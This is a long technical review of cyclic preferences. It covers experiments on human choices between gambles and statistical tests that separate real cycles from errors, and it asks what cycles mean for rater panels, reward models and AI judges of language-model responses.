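A person who reverses 18% of her answers, for example, has an error rate of 10%. The researcher estimates this rate separately for each pair, because some choices are harder than others. He then estimates how common each of the eight possible patterns of true preferences is, including the two cyclic ones. Finally, he tests whether the model fits the data significantly worse if he assumes that nobody has a cyclic preference.

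Repeating the comparisons helps distinguish cyclic preferences from random mistakes, because a cycle caused by mistakes rarely occurs twice. The rater in the first section, who had a fixed ranking and a 10% error rate, produced a cycle in 9% of her passes through the three pairs. She would produce the same cycle on two consecutive passes 0.7% of the time. A rater with the same error rate and a real cyclic preference would do so 53% of the time.

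Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, applied this method to Tversky's gambles. In their first study, 417 students judged every pair twice, with prizes and probabilities shown as numbers. For gambles a, c and e, five students repeated the cycle that Tversky had predicted, five repeated the reverse cycle, and 220 ranked e first, c second and a third both times. From the error rates, they estimated that about 5% of the students had cyclic preferences. The estimate was 1% for another 327 students, who saw prizes 100 times as large.

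By Tversky's looser screening criterion, 8% of one group and 9% of the other would have counted as cyclic, compared with 36% of the students Tversky had not selected in advance. Birnbaum and Gutierrez suspected that the discs explained the difference, so they ran the study again and showed some people the discs without numbers. They estimated that about 6% of these people had cyclic preferences, and they could reject the hypothesis that none did. The estimates were 1% to 2% for people who saw the discs with numbers.

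Birnbaum and Gutierrez concluded that these few people probably did not follow Tversky's semiorder. A person who follows it ignores any attribute on which two options are equal. They therefore offered a safe and a risky gamble with identical probabilities, once with a 5% chance of the larger prize and once with a 95% chance. Someone following the semiorder should choose the safe gamble both times or the risky one both times. Of the 37 people in this study who met Tversky's looser criterion, 26 consistently took the safe gamble at 5% and the risky one at 95%.

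Birnbaum and Gutierrez think these people could not see the difference between two similar discs. If so, better information would remove most of the cycles. A rater may produce cycles for the same reason if she overlooks a minor factual error when she compares two similar responses.

### Gambles that produce more cycles

These results concern one set of gambles. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed new gambles and found far more cycles. They gave 100 University of Warwick students sets of three gambles and asked about each pair twice, with other tasks in between. In the most striking set, each gamble had three equally likely prizes.

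| Lottery | Prizes |
|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 |

Lottery X pays more than lottery Y two thirds of the time, Y pays more than lottery Z two thirds of the time, and Z pays more than X five ninths of the time. A person who always picks the lottery more likely to pay the higher prize will therefore form a cycle, choosing X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

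In this set, 59% of the students' answers formed a cycle, averaged over the two rounds. Surprisingly, the most common cycle ran in the other direction. Students chose Y over X 71.5% of the time, Z over Y 64.5% and X over Z 73%. These rates add up to 2.09, almost the same total as in the uneven cycle. A focus on large gaps would produce cycles in this direction, whereas May's students had cycles in the counting direction.

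Cycles were less common in the other sets. They averaged 26.5% across ten sets, and a cycle was the most common pattern in three of them. The figure was only 6% in an eleventh set, which the researchers included as a control.

Cycles made up an average of 26.5% of all patterns, close to the 25% that coin-flipping would give, so the repeated answers are more informative. Students gave the same three answers in both rounds on 366 of 1,000 occasions, and 117 of these repeated patterns (32%) were cycles, a higher share than among all patterns. If mistakes had caused the cycles, the share should have been lower among repeated patterns, as it was in the first study by Birnbaum and Gutierrez, where cycles made up about 10% of all patterns but 4% of repeated ones. In Butler and Pogrebna's experiment, the half of the students who changed their answers least also had a third more cycles than the rest.

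Butler and Pogrebna also asked the students to rank all three lotteries together, which bears on Tullock's objection to May. In the set above, students chose the certain £10 (Y) over lottery Z only 35.5% of the time, but ranked it first of the three 48.5% of the time. Consistent rankings cannot produce this result, because whenever Y ranks first, it also ranks above Z. Across the ten sets, students who chose Z over Y as a pair kept that order in the full ranking only 47% of the time. When they answered the same paired question twice, they gave the same answer 68% of the time.

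Students can therefore rank three options even when their choices between pairs of those options would form a cycle, as Tullock suggested. But ranking is a different comparison, because the third option affects the result, so it does not reveal the preferences behind the paired choices.

Butler and Pogrebna chose lotteries they expected to produce cycles. In a small pilot using the lotteries in the table, 19 of 27 people made choices that formed a cycle. Their percentages therefore describe how people respond to unusually difficult choices and don't estimate how often cycles occur in general. Unlike Tversky, however, they did not select participants for having made cyclic choices.

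Birnbaum, who had previously found few cycles, reanalysed Butler and Pogrebna's data in 2020 with the true-and-error model. He estimated that 29% of the preference patterns were cyclic, 18% in the more common direction and 11% in the other. The evidence for cycles was statistically significant in four of the 11 sets. Butler and Pogrebna had asked each question only twice, so it remained unclear whether a few people were always cyclic or many people were cyclic some of the time.

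Birnbaum's 2021 experiment used the same design and asked each question 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Seven of the 22 participants showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time. Most of the others gave answers consistent with transitivity.

Fourteen participants also showed evidence that their real preferences changed during the study. For 21 of the 22, answers tended to differ more between sessions that were further apart, as gradual change would produce. Regenwetter and colleagues were therefore right that a person's preferences vary over time. However, their statistical test assumes that every choice is an independent draw from the same distribution, and Birnbaum found systematic violations of that assumption.

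Alós-Ferrer and colleagues (2024) separate preferences from noise by looking at how long people take to choose as well as what they choose, since people tend to decide faster when they have a stronger preference. They concluded that a sizeable share of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity in two existing datasets reflected cyclic preferences rather than noise.

### Why a low rate of cycles proves little

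A person with no stable preferences will still produce few cycles. Even a coin-flipper avoids one 75% of the time.

Butler and Pogrebna cite a related result that Ariel Rubinstein and Uzi Segal proved in 2012. Suppose a person compares two uncertain options by sampling one possible outcome of each and picking the option with the better outcome, taking new samples for every comparison. With three options, her choices form a cycle at most 8/27 of the time (about 30%), and any particular cycle at most a quarter of the time.

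The lotteries in the table reach this limit. Someone who samples outcomes chooses X over Y with probability 2/3, Y over Z with probability 2/3, and Z over X with probability 5/9. She makes all three choices, which form a cycle, on 20/81 of her passes and produces the reverse cycle on 4/81, so 8/27 of her passes are cyclic. Her answers look transitive on the rest, more than 70%, even though she has no ranking.

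A low rate of cycles is therefore weak evidence of transitive preferences. Repeated rankings are better evidence. In the first study by Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 62% of the students gave the same three answers about gambles a, c and e both times, compared with the 12.5% expected if they had flipped coins, and nearly all of the repeated patterns were transitive. Those students probably had stable rankings of the three gambles.

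Similar limits help show when there are too many cycles for chance to explain. Butler and Pogrebna apply the limit of 8/27 to random rankings in general, but the correct limit is one third. If a person picks one of the three rankings in the even cycle at random before each choice, she produces one cycle 8/27 of the time and the reverse cycle 1/27 of the time. No other mixture of rankings gives a higher total. If she has a fixed ranking but guesses the answer to one of the three questions, the rate can reach 50%. The 59% for the lotteries in the table is above both limits, so it is difficult to explain without real cyclic preferences.

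May's result does not exceed these limits. If each of his students had considered only one attribute in each comparison, chosen at random each time, about 18 of the 62 would have produced the cycle he observed and about two would have produced the reverse cycle. The actual numbers were 17 and none. His students may have counted attributes, as he believed, but they may also have switched from one attribute to another without any settled preference.

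### Designing a test for cycles

May could have separated these explanations by asking the same students his questions again. A student who counts attributes would produce the same cycle each time, apart from mistakes, while one who picks attributes at random would repeat it only 8/27 of the time.

A study of raters needs the same kind of repetition. Each rater should judge all three pairs from the same three responses at least twice in one session, with enough other comparisons in between that she does not remember her answers. The researcher can then estimate her error rate from how often she reverses a judgement within the session. Further sessions on other days would show whether her preferences change, if the researcher records who made each judgement and when.

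Regenwetter and colleagues recommend letting people say they are indifferent, which would remove the noise that forced choices add. The researcher should also predict the direction of the cycle in advance. A cycle that matches the prediction is stronger evidence than one found by searching many sets of responses for any cycle, although May's case shows that mistakes can also produce more cycles in one direction than the other.

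Detecting a cycle that only slightly exceeds the limit for consistent raters requires many judgements. In the uneven cycle, the win rates add up to 2.1, and the limit is 2. With 20 comparisons of each pair, as in Tversky's experiment, the standard error of the total is about 0.17, which is too large to detect the excess of 0.1 reliably. A researcher would need about 230 comparisons of each pair to make the excess twice the standard error, and would still need repeated answers from the same raters to rule out mistakes.

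## How can raters who are each consistent produce a cycle together?

In the first section, three consistent raters who each judged by a different attribute produced a Condorcet cycle. A larger panel also produces a cycle if a third of the raters judge only by accuracy, a third only by completeness and a third only by clarity. They vote as follows on the three responses about compound interest.

| Comparison | Accuracy raters | Completeness raters | Clarity raters | Winner |
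|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | A | A |
| B and C | B | B | C | B |
| C and A | A | C | C | C |

Each response beats the next by two to one, which gives the even cycle.

The groups do not have to be equal in size. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) gives the win rates for any mix of these three rankings. Only the completeness raters prefer B to A, and in each of the other two pairs, too, only one group prefers the losing response. The panel therefore produces a cycle whenever every group makes up less than half of it. With 40% accuracy raters, 35% completeness raters and 25% clarity raters, the win rates are 65%, 75% and 60%. A single rater who gave the attributes those weights and ignored the size of each lead had the same win rates.

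A real panel would also include people with the other three possible rankings. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) states the condition for a cycle in terms of the shares of raters holding each of the six rankings. The condition implies that more than half the raters must hold rankings from the example. Each of those rankings agrees with two of the verdicts A over B, B over C and C over A, and each of the other three agrees with only one. The three win rates therefore add up to 1 plus the share of raters who hold a ranking from the example. In a cycle, each win rate exceeds 0.5, so the total exceeds 1.5 and that share exceeds 0.5.

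### How likely is a majority cycle?

Voting theorists often start by assuming that each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking. With three raters and three responses, a cycle then requires the raters to hold three different rankings that fit together as in the example. This happens in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6%. With many raters, A's lead over B, B's lead over C and C's lead over A behave like normally distributed variables with a correlation of −1/3 between each pair. The majorities form a cycle if all three leads have the same sign, which has probability

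1/4 − (3/2π) · arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.088

or about 9%. Liu and colleagues get about 6% from a different assumption, in which the shares of the six rankings are themselves random.

Cycles become much more likely with more responses, because more sets of three could form one. Ten responses contain 120 such sets. If each has a 9% chance of being cyclic, an average of 10.8 will be cyclic.

These figures assume that raters share no standards, and even slight agreement can remove most of the cycles. Suppose 10% of raters rank the responses A, B, C and the rest choose rankings at random. A is then expected to beat B, B to beat C, and A to beat C, each with 55% of the vote. With 1,000 raters, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a cycle would require at least one of these votes to differ from its expected share by more than three standard errors.

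Raters can avoid a majority cycle without agreeing on a whole ranking. If they all agree that B is not the worst of three responses A, B and C, no majority cycle can occur. Anyone who prefers A to B must rank them A, B, C, so if most raters prefer A to B, most also prefer A to C. This rules out a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the same argument rules out the reverse cycle. Guidelines that give raters a common standard should therefore make majority cycles rarer, to the extent that raters follow them.

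### Cycles among many model responses

Liu and colleagues ask when a reward model can reproduce the majority's choices, meaning that it gives the higher reward to whichever response wins a majority. This is less demanding than matching the win rates exactly. Without ties, such rewards exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

Any cycle of more than three responses contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Checking every set of three responses is therefore enough to find out whether there are any cycles.

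Their main result on cycles concerns a panel of at least three raters who judge n responses. They prove that

P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The theorem does not give values for the constants, so it doesn't show how likely a cycle is among, say, ten responses.

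The result assumes that every rater has a strict ranking of all n responses, drawn independently from the same distribution. In the simplest version, all rankings are equally likely. The more general version uses the Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight λ. A rater builds her ranking from the top, filling each place with one of the remaining responses, chosen with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay between two fixed limits, so no response can be arbitrarily better or worse than the rest.

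However, under these assumptions, a scalar reward model can still exactly represent the win rates in the population that the raters come from. In the Luce model, a randomly chosen rater prefers A to B with probability λ(A) / (λ(A) + λ(B)), which is the Bradley-Terry model with the logarithm of the weight λ as the reward. The population therefore has no majority cycle. The cycles arise because a finite panel is an imperfect sample of that population.

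For example, if A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1, three raters produce a cycle 2.5% of the time, and this probability falls towards zero as more raters join. The theorem instead covers the case where the number of raters stays fixed while the number of responses grows. Eventually, many responses have nearly equal weights, and a small panel's votes between them are close to coin flips.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will, with high probability, fail to capture human preferences accurately. Their proof supports this for the majority votes of a fixed panel over many responses, but not for the wider population in their model. The three groups in the example above are better evidence that a population's preferences can be cyclic, because their cycle remains no matter how many raters join in the same proportions.

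The theorem also treats every response as a separate option. In the Luce model, a rater may rank one response first and a close paraphrase of it last. Halpern and colleagues point out that responses sampled from a language model often give the same answer in slightly different words. A hundred responses may therefore contain only a few different answers, and cycles among paraphrases would matter little.

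A response can also beat all the others even when those others form a cycle. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. They prove that such a winner becomes less likely as the number of responses, n, grows. With three raters, the probability shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Whether such a winner exists affects which policy is best when majorities are cyclic, as the later section on Nash learning discusses.

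### Does a cycle belong to a person or to the pool?

Preference datasets often have one label for each pair, from whichever rater happened to see it. Even if a developer collects enough labels to estimate the win rates precisely, very different populations can produce the same rates. Three populations that would all produce the even cycle are:

| Population | Two raters disagree | One rater disagrees with herself |
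|---|---|---|
| Three equal groups, each with a fixed ranking | 44% | 0% |
| Everyone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but errs a third of the time | 44% | 44% |
| Two thirds always have that cyclic preference and one third always have the reverse | 44% | 0% |

The percentages are for two answers to the same question. A developer who doesn't know who gave each answer sees the same win rates in all three cases.

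Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices reveal the overall balance of preference on a question, but not why people disagree. An even split could come from people who answer at random, from two firmly opposed camps, or from people who would have declined to choose if they could. Asking the same rater twice separates lasting disagreement from noise. In their model,

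(rate at which two raters disagree) − (rate at which one rater disagrees with herself) = τ/2

where τ measures how much the raters' underlying preferences differ. In the first population, the gap is 44 percentage points, so τ is about 0.89. In the second, the gap and τ are both zero. Saravanan and colleagues checked their results on simulated data, and have not shown how large τ is in any real preference dataset.

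To find the source of a cycle, a researcher needs the same rater's answers on all three pairs. Repeating one question is not enough, because the first and third populations in the table have the same τ even though everyone is transitive in one and nobody is in the other.

### How rankings help to identify groups of raters

Even if a researcher assumes that each rater is consistent, she usually can't tell from win rates what groups the panel contains. Suppose half the raters rank the responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, just as it would if all six rankings were equally common. There are only three win rates but five independent shares to estimate, since the shares of raters who hold each of the six rankings must add up to 100%.

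The even cycle is an exception because consistent raters can produce it only by dividing equally among the three rankings in the example.

A ranking of three responses avoids the problem because it records one person's preferences across all three pairs. The researcher can then count how many people gave each ranking. Raheja and Pochhi write that identifying types of rater requires rankings of three or more responses rather than pairwise preferences alone.

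We can't work out what share of raters holds each ranking if each rater judges only one pair, but we can if each judges two. For example, a consistent rater who prefers A to B and B to C must rank them A, B, C. Suppose some raters compare A with B and B with C, others compare B with C and C with A, and the rest compare C with A and A with B. Their pairs of answers are enough to work out the shares of all six rankings, provided that raters make no mistakes and the researcher assigns the questions at random.

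Halpern and colleagues describe work, including *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026), which shows that one comparison per rater cannot distinguish an indifferent population from an evenly split one. Two comparisons per rater can identify the types of rater under mild conditions, and asking each rater for the best of three responses can do so under different conditions.

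Because a ranking cannot contain a cycle, however, rankings cannot test whether the raters are consistent in the first place.

### Several orderings in one language model

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests whether a mixture of consistent orderings can explain a model's repeated answers, the same question that arises with labels from a crowd. The researchers asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items on each of four tasks. They judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The car dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. The researchers gave each model every pair in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions.

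The researchers first tested strong stochastic transitivity, which is stricter than the weak version. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Any model that gives each item one score and adds the same kind of random noise to every score satisfies this condition. In nearly all cases, the observed violations were larger than such a model would produce, and the violations remained when they analysed each wording and order separately. The typical excess ranged from almost nothing for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine.

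Not all these violations are cycles. Bob's adviser chose A over C less often than A over B, which violates the strong condition without forming a majority cycle. Birnbaum's point about uneven error rates also applies here, so the test is evidence against a single ordering with uniform noise, but not against one with uneven noise.

Some violations were cycles, though. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

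To explain such patterns, the researchers fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models:

P(A beats B) = Σₖ wₖ [aₖ/2 + (1 − aₖ) · σ(rₖ(A) − rₖ(B))]

For each answer, the language model behaves as if it picks ordering k with probability wₖ. It then guesses with probability aₖ and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry model with that ordering's rewards, rₖ. It would produce the even cycle if it had three equally likely orderings with the panel's rankings, large gaps between rewards and no guessing.

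The effective number of orderings, which gives less weight to rare ones, ranged from 1 to 4.89. The highest figures are the least reliable, because in tests on simulated data the method worked well with up to four orderings but less well with five.

### Does the mixture predict better?

A mixture can fit the data better simply because it has more parameters. The researchers therefore held out a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted the models to the rest and predicted the missing win rates. The mixture matched or beat single-ordering models in most cases. Its advantage was largest on the Moral Machine and half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and cities. The researchers plot the improvements in squared error but do not state an average gain, so the evidence that the mixture often predicts better is clearer than the size of the improvement.

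Having many orderings also did not guarantee better predictions. The researchers attribute the small gains on jokes and cities to the models having nearly a single ordering, but their estimates do not fit this explanation. Five of the seven models had more than one ordering on jokes, and OLMo 3 7B had an effective number of 4.86 orderings on cities.

The Moral Machine is the best case for treating apparent incoherence as a mixture of coherent views. When the researchers fitted the same model to human answers, the largest component, with 59% of the weight, favored protecting children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favored protecting doctors and executives. A pooled ranking of the human answers would have hidden this minority view. Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering, which resembled the largest human component.

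On factual questions, the orderings are harder to interpret as points of view. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Denver actually ranks 19th. Each ordering is transitive, but the differences between them reflect persistent confusion about Denver rather than a disagreement about values.

The mixture also does not explain many of the violations. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the researchers found significant violations but fitted essentially one ordering. OLMo 3 7B on half-lives is the clearest example, with a typical excess of nearly 8 percentage points. Something other than several orderings must explain these cases, such as errors that are more common on certain pairs.

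A language model could also have cyclic preferences of its own. The people in the Moral Machine differ in age, sex, profession and whether they are crossing legally, so a language model that compares them attribute by attribute could form a cycle without switching between orderings. The researchers mention this kind of explanation but compare the mixture only with single-ordering models, so the mixture's better predictions don't show that it would outperform a model that allows cyclic preferences.

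The triangle inequality limits a mixture of orderings in one language model just as it limits a panel of raters, so it can test whether such a mixture could explain a model's cycle. A mixture could explain a model that produced the even cycle, but not one that reliably produced the uneven cycle.

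## How often do cycles appear in judgements of language model responses?

Most preference data cannot reveal a cycle, because they do not include a separate judgement of each pair among three responses to the same prompt.

Even a very large dataset can be almost useless for measuring how often cycles occur. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions. At least 95% of these preferences come from SHP-2, a collection of discussions on sites such as Reddit and Stack Exchange. SHP-2 infers preferences from readers' votes instead of direct comparisons, treating a comment as preferred to an earlier one if it has a higher score. Scores put the comments in order, so these labels cannot form a cycle, whatever the readers thought. The paper reports how often AI judges form cycles but gives no rate for the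 human labels.

Some researchers have also constructed cycles from the separate ratings of each attribute in the UltraFeedback dataset, but those cycles depend on the rule the researchers used to combine the ratings.

### What rate would chance produce?

A judge who decides each comparison by coin flip produces a cycle in 25% of triples, but this baseline applies only when every comparison has a winner. If the judge can also declare a tie, each triple has 27 possible sets of verdicts, and 14 of them contradict every ranking, even rankings that allow ties. A judge who picked at random between win, loss and tie would therefore violate transitivity in 52% of triples.

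A cycle rate far below 25% can still come entirely from noise. Suppose a judge's verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model and the rewards of A, B and C are equally spaced. Her underlying preferences are transitive, but her individual verdicts will sometimes form a cycle.

| A beats B, and B beats C | A beats C | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 73% | 88% | 12.7% |
| 88% | 98% | 2.8% |
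| 95% | 99.8% | 0.4% |

A cycle rate of 3% is therefore no evidence of cyclic preferences by itself. The direction of the cycles would be better evidence, because Bradley-Terry noise produces both directions equally often: the differences in reward around a loop add up to zero. If a judge saw the same three responses many times and her cycles mostly ran one way, this noise could not explain them.

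### Human raters

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the consistency of human judgements with SAGE, a test they designed for AI judges. SAGE has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six, so the answers are closer in quality. For the human baseline, 20 graduate students compared every pair of answers to 50 of the questions. They took an average of 7.3 minutes per comparison on the easy version and 10.4 on the hard one.

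The test shows each pair in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts per question, and produces two scores. Intra-pair instability (IPI) is the share of pairs for which the verdict differs between the two orders. Weak total order violation (TOV) is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| IPI | 0.145 | 0.332 |
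| TOV | 2.24 | 6.52 |
| Changes that order disagreements alone require | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Remaining changes | 0.1 | 1.5 |

TOV reflects disagreements between the two orders as well as cycles, so it isn't a cycle rate. A ranking gives only one answer for each pair, so whenever the two orders lead to different verdicts, at least one verdict must change. With 15 pairs per question, the IPI scores account for at least 2.2 of the 2.24 changes on the easy questions and 5.0 of the 6.52 on the hard ones. Only the remainder, about 1.5 changes on the hard questions, could reflect cycles. If the students declared no ties, that amounts to reversing fewer than one of the 15 pairs per question.

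Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different students so that nobody could answer from memory. This is a sensible way to measure how far people agree, but it mixes differences between students with any inconsistency within one student. The remaining changes could come from a student with cyclic preferences, from consistent students who disagree, or from mistakes, so the scores do not support the conclusion that individual raters lack transitive preferences.

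Votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two models, provide larger samples but less detail. In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) examined tables of win rates from Chatbot Arena and other public sources. In every table, one model beat all the others, but the models below it did not always form a ranking. Two of the four tables for text responses contained a cycle. In one, on questions about images, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp beat all three. The other cycle was among three weaker models in an early Arena dataset in which GPT-4 beat every other model. Five models compared on ordinary text prompts formed no cycles.

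Gharat and colleagues call such violations quite common in real preference data, but they count any win rate above 50% as a victory, however narrow. In their Arena data on image generation, model B beats model D 52% of the time, D beats C 52% of the time and C beats B 51% of the time. It takes about 10,000 comparisons for a win rate of 51% to be two standard errors above an even split. For the early Arena dataset, they required just one comparison per pair of models. The three image-generation rates also add up to 1.55, well below 2, the highest total that a mixture of consistent rankings can produce.

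A cycle between models can also appear when no prompt has a cycle between responses. Suppose users' prompts divide equally into coding, mathematics and fiction, and everyone ranks the models X, Y, Z on coding, Y, Z, X on mathematics and Z, X, Y on fiction. Over all prompts, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each two thirds of the time. Pooling prompts can thus create a cycle in the same way as pooling raters.

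Neither source can show how often one person's preferences form a cycle. The students in the SAGE baseline never judged the same pair twice, and the Arena win rates combine votes from many users. Asking each person to judge the same pairs repeatedly, as Birnbaum did with gambles, would provide that evidence.

### GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges

AI judges are easier to study because a researcher can ask them about every pair. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions with responses available from many models. For each instruction, they took responses from three models and had GPT-4-Turbo or GPT-3.5-Turbo judge all three pairs. They showed each pair in both orders, twice per order, and averaged the probabilities the judge gave each response. They counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5%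 as a tie.

Xu and colleagues' main measure is the percentage of non-transitive cases (PNT), the share of instructions on which the three verdicts are inconsistent with any ranking. PNT ranged from 4.0% to 8.5% for GPT-4-Turbo and from 21% to 23% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. These percentages include the 12 non-transitive patterns that involve ties as well as the two strict cycles, so the 25% benchmark does not apply. When they removed the tie threshold, so that nearly every comparison had a winner, the rates fell sharply.

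| Gaps in quality between the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, strict cycles | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, strict cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both large | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Large, then small | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Small, then large | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Both small | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

Some of the patterns with ties can come from a consistent judge. For example, a judge might follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with rewards of 0.16 for A, 0.08 for B and 0 for C. She prefers A to B and B to C with probability 52%, which the threshold turns into ties, and she prefers A to C with probability 54%, which counts as a win. Her verdicts are non-transitive by this definition, even though they follow from a single reward for each response.

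GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when comparing responses from models of similar quality. With three well-separated models (GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat and Mistral-7B), its judgements formed a strict cycle on two of the 805 instructions. With three closely matched ones (Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, Claude 3 Sonnet and an early GPT-4), they did so on 23. Noise would produce such a rise, as the Bradley-Terry table shows, but so would preferences based on attributes, because cycles should mainly occur when the responses' strengths and weaknesses nearly balance.

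PNT treats a narrow violation the same as a wide one, so Xu and colleagues also define a soft non-transitivity deviation (SNTD). It starts by converting each probability p that one response beats another into log-odds:

s = ln(p / (1 − p))

Under the Bradley-Terry model, log-odds add up, so s(A, C) must equal s(A, B) + s(B, C). The measure predicts each of the three probabilities from the other two and compares it with the judge's actual probability using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. SNTD is the average divergence over the three pairs. In the even cycle, A beats B two thirds of the time and B beats C equally often, so the model predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, but it does so only a third of the time.

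The deviation was between 0.11 and 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo and about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. SNTD measures how badly the Bradley-Terry model fits, so a high SNTD does not require a cycle. Bob's adviser, who chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%, would also have a positive score, because under that model the first two rates imply about 99% for the third.

### Cycles between whole models

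Xu and colleagues also compared 20 models by averaging GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions. None of the 1,140 triples of models was cyclic. A cycle did appear when they used a less accurate method, a single call per pair with the responses in random order. Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, Yi-34B-Chat beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat.

Smaller departures from the Bradley-Terry model remained. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with each other, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that GPT-4-Turbo should also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

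Such differences matter to anyone who ranks models by their win rate against one fixed opponent, as AlpacaEval does. Xu and colleagues tried each of the 20 models as the opponent, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. A leaderboard can depend on the choice of opponent even when there are no cycles between models. Comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human rankings from 95.0% to 96.4%.

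### Position bias and near-ties

AI judges often favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. This position bias can create cycles or hide them, depending on how the researcher arranges the pairs. A judge that always picks the first response would give the following results.

| How the researcher shows the pairs | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|
| A before B, B before C, A before C | 0% |
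| A before B, B before C, C before A | 100% |
| Random order for each pair | 25% |
| Both orders, averaged | 0%, because every pair is a tie |

GPT-3.5-Turbo came close to this extreme. On more than 96% of instructions, reversing the order changed its verdict on at least one of the three pairs. Averaging the two orders left many probabilities near 50%, which is why its rate was so high when ties counted. It formed few strict cycles, but that does not mean it judged quality well. Xu and colleagues suggest that once averaging had removed most of the position bias, other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer responses, decided the outcome. A judge that always picked the longer response would never form a cycle, because lengths can be ranked.

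Nearly all of GPT-4-Turbo's strict cycles involved a verdict that depended on the order of the responses. With the three closely matched models, its verdicts on all three pairs stayed the same when the order was swapped on 217 instructions, and only one of these (0.5%) had a cycle. The other 588 instructions had 22 cycles (3.7%). Xu and colleagues argue that position bias cannot be the only cause, since some violations occur without it. They propose that the judge's criteria work like rock-paper-scissors when responses are similar, but one cycle in 217 instructions is weak evidence for that.

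Position bias and near-ties are hard to separate, because a bias towards the first response changes a verdict only if it is stronger than the judge's preference between the two responses. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had AI judges compare texts that people had already rated. When GPT-5.4-mini judged which of two school texts was easier to understand, it gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of the pairs with the closest human ratings and 96% of the pairs with ratings furthest apart.

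Showing the responses in both orders helps a reasonably good judge. Compared with random order, it reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17% to 44%, with the smallest reduction for the closely matched models. It slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's violations because it turned so many of that judge's verdicts into ties.

### Newer measurements

Newer judges do not have consistently lower cycle rates than GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. In the study of long answers, Jahan and colleagues found a violation rate of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-flash. They do not report how many triples these percentages are based on.

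Their rates also need a different baseline. They call a triple untestable if B wins or loses both of its comparisons with A and C, because no verdict on A and C could then complete a cycle. If they left out all such triples, a judge that flipped coins would produce cycles in 50% of the rest. With a consistent judge, only about a third of triples would remain, those in which B ranks in the middle, so the three rates would correspond to about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triples.

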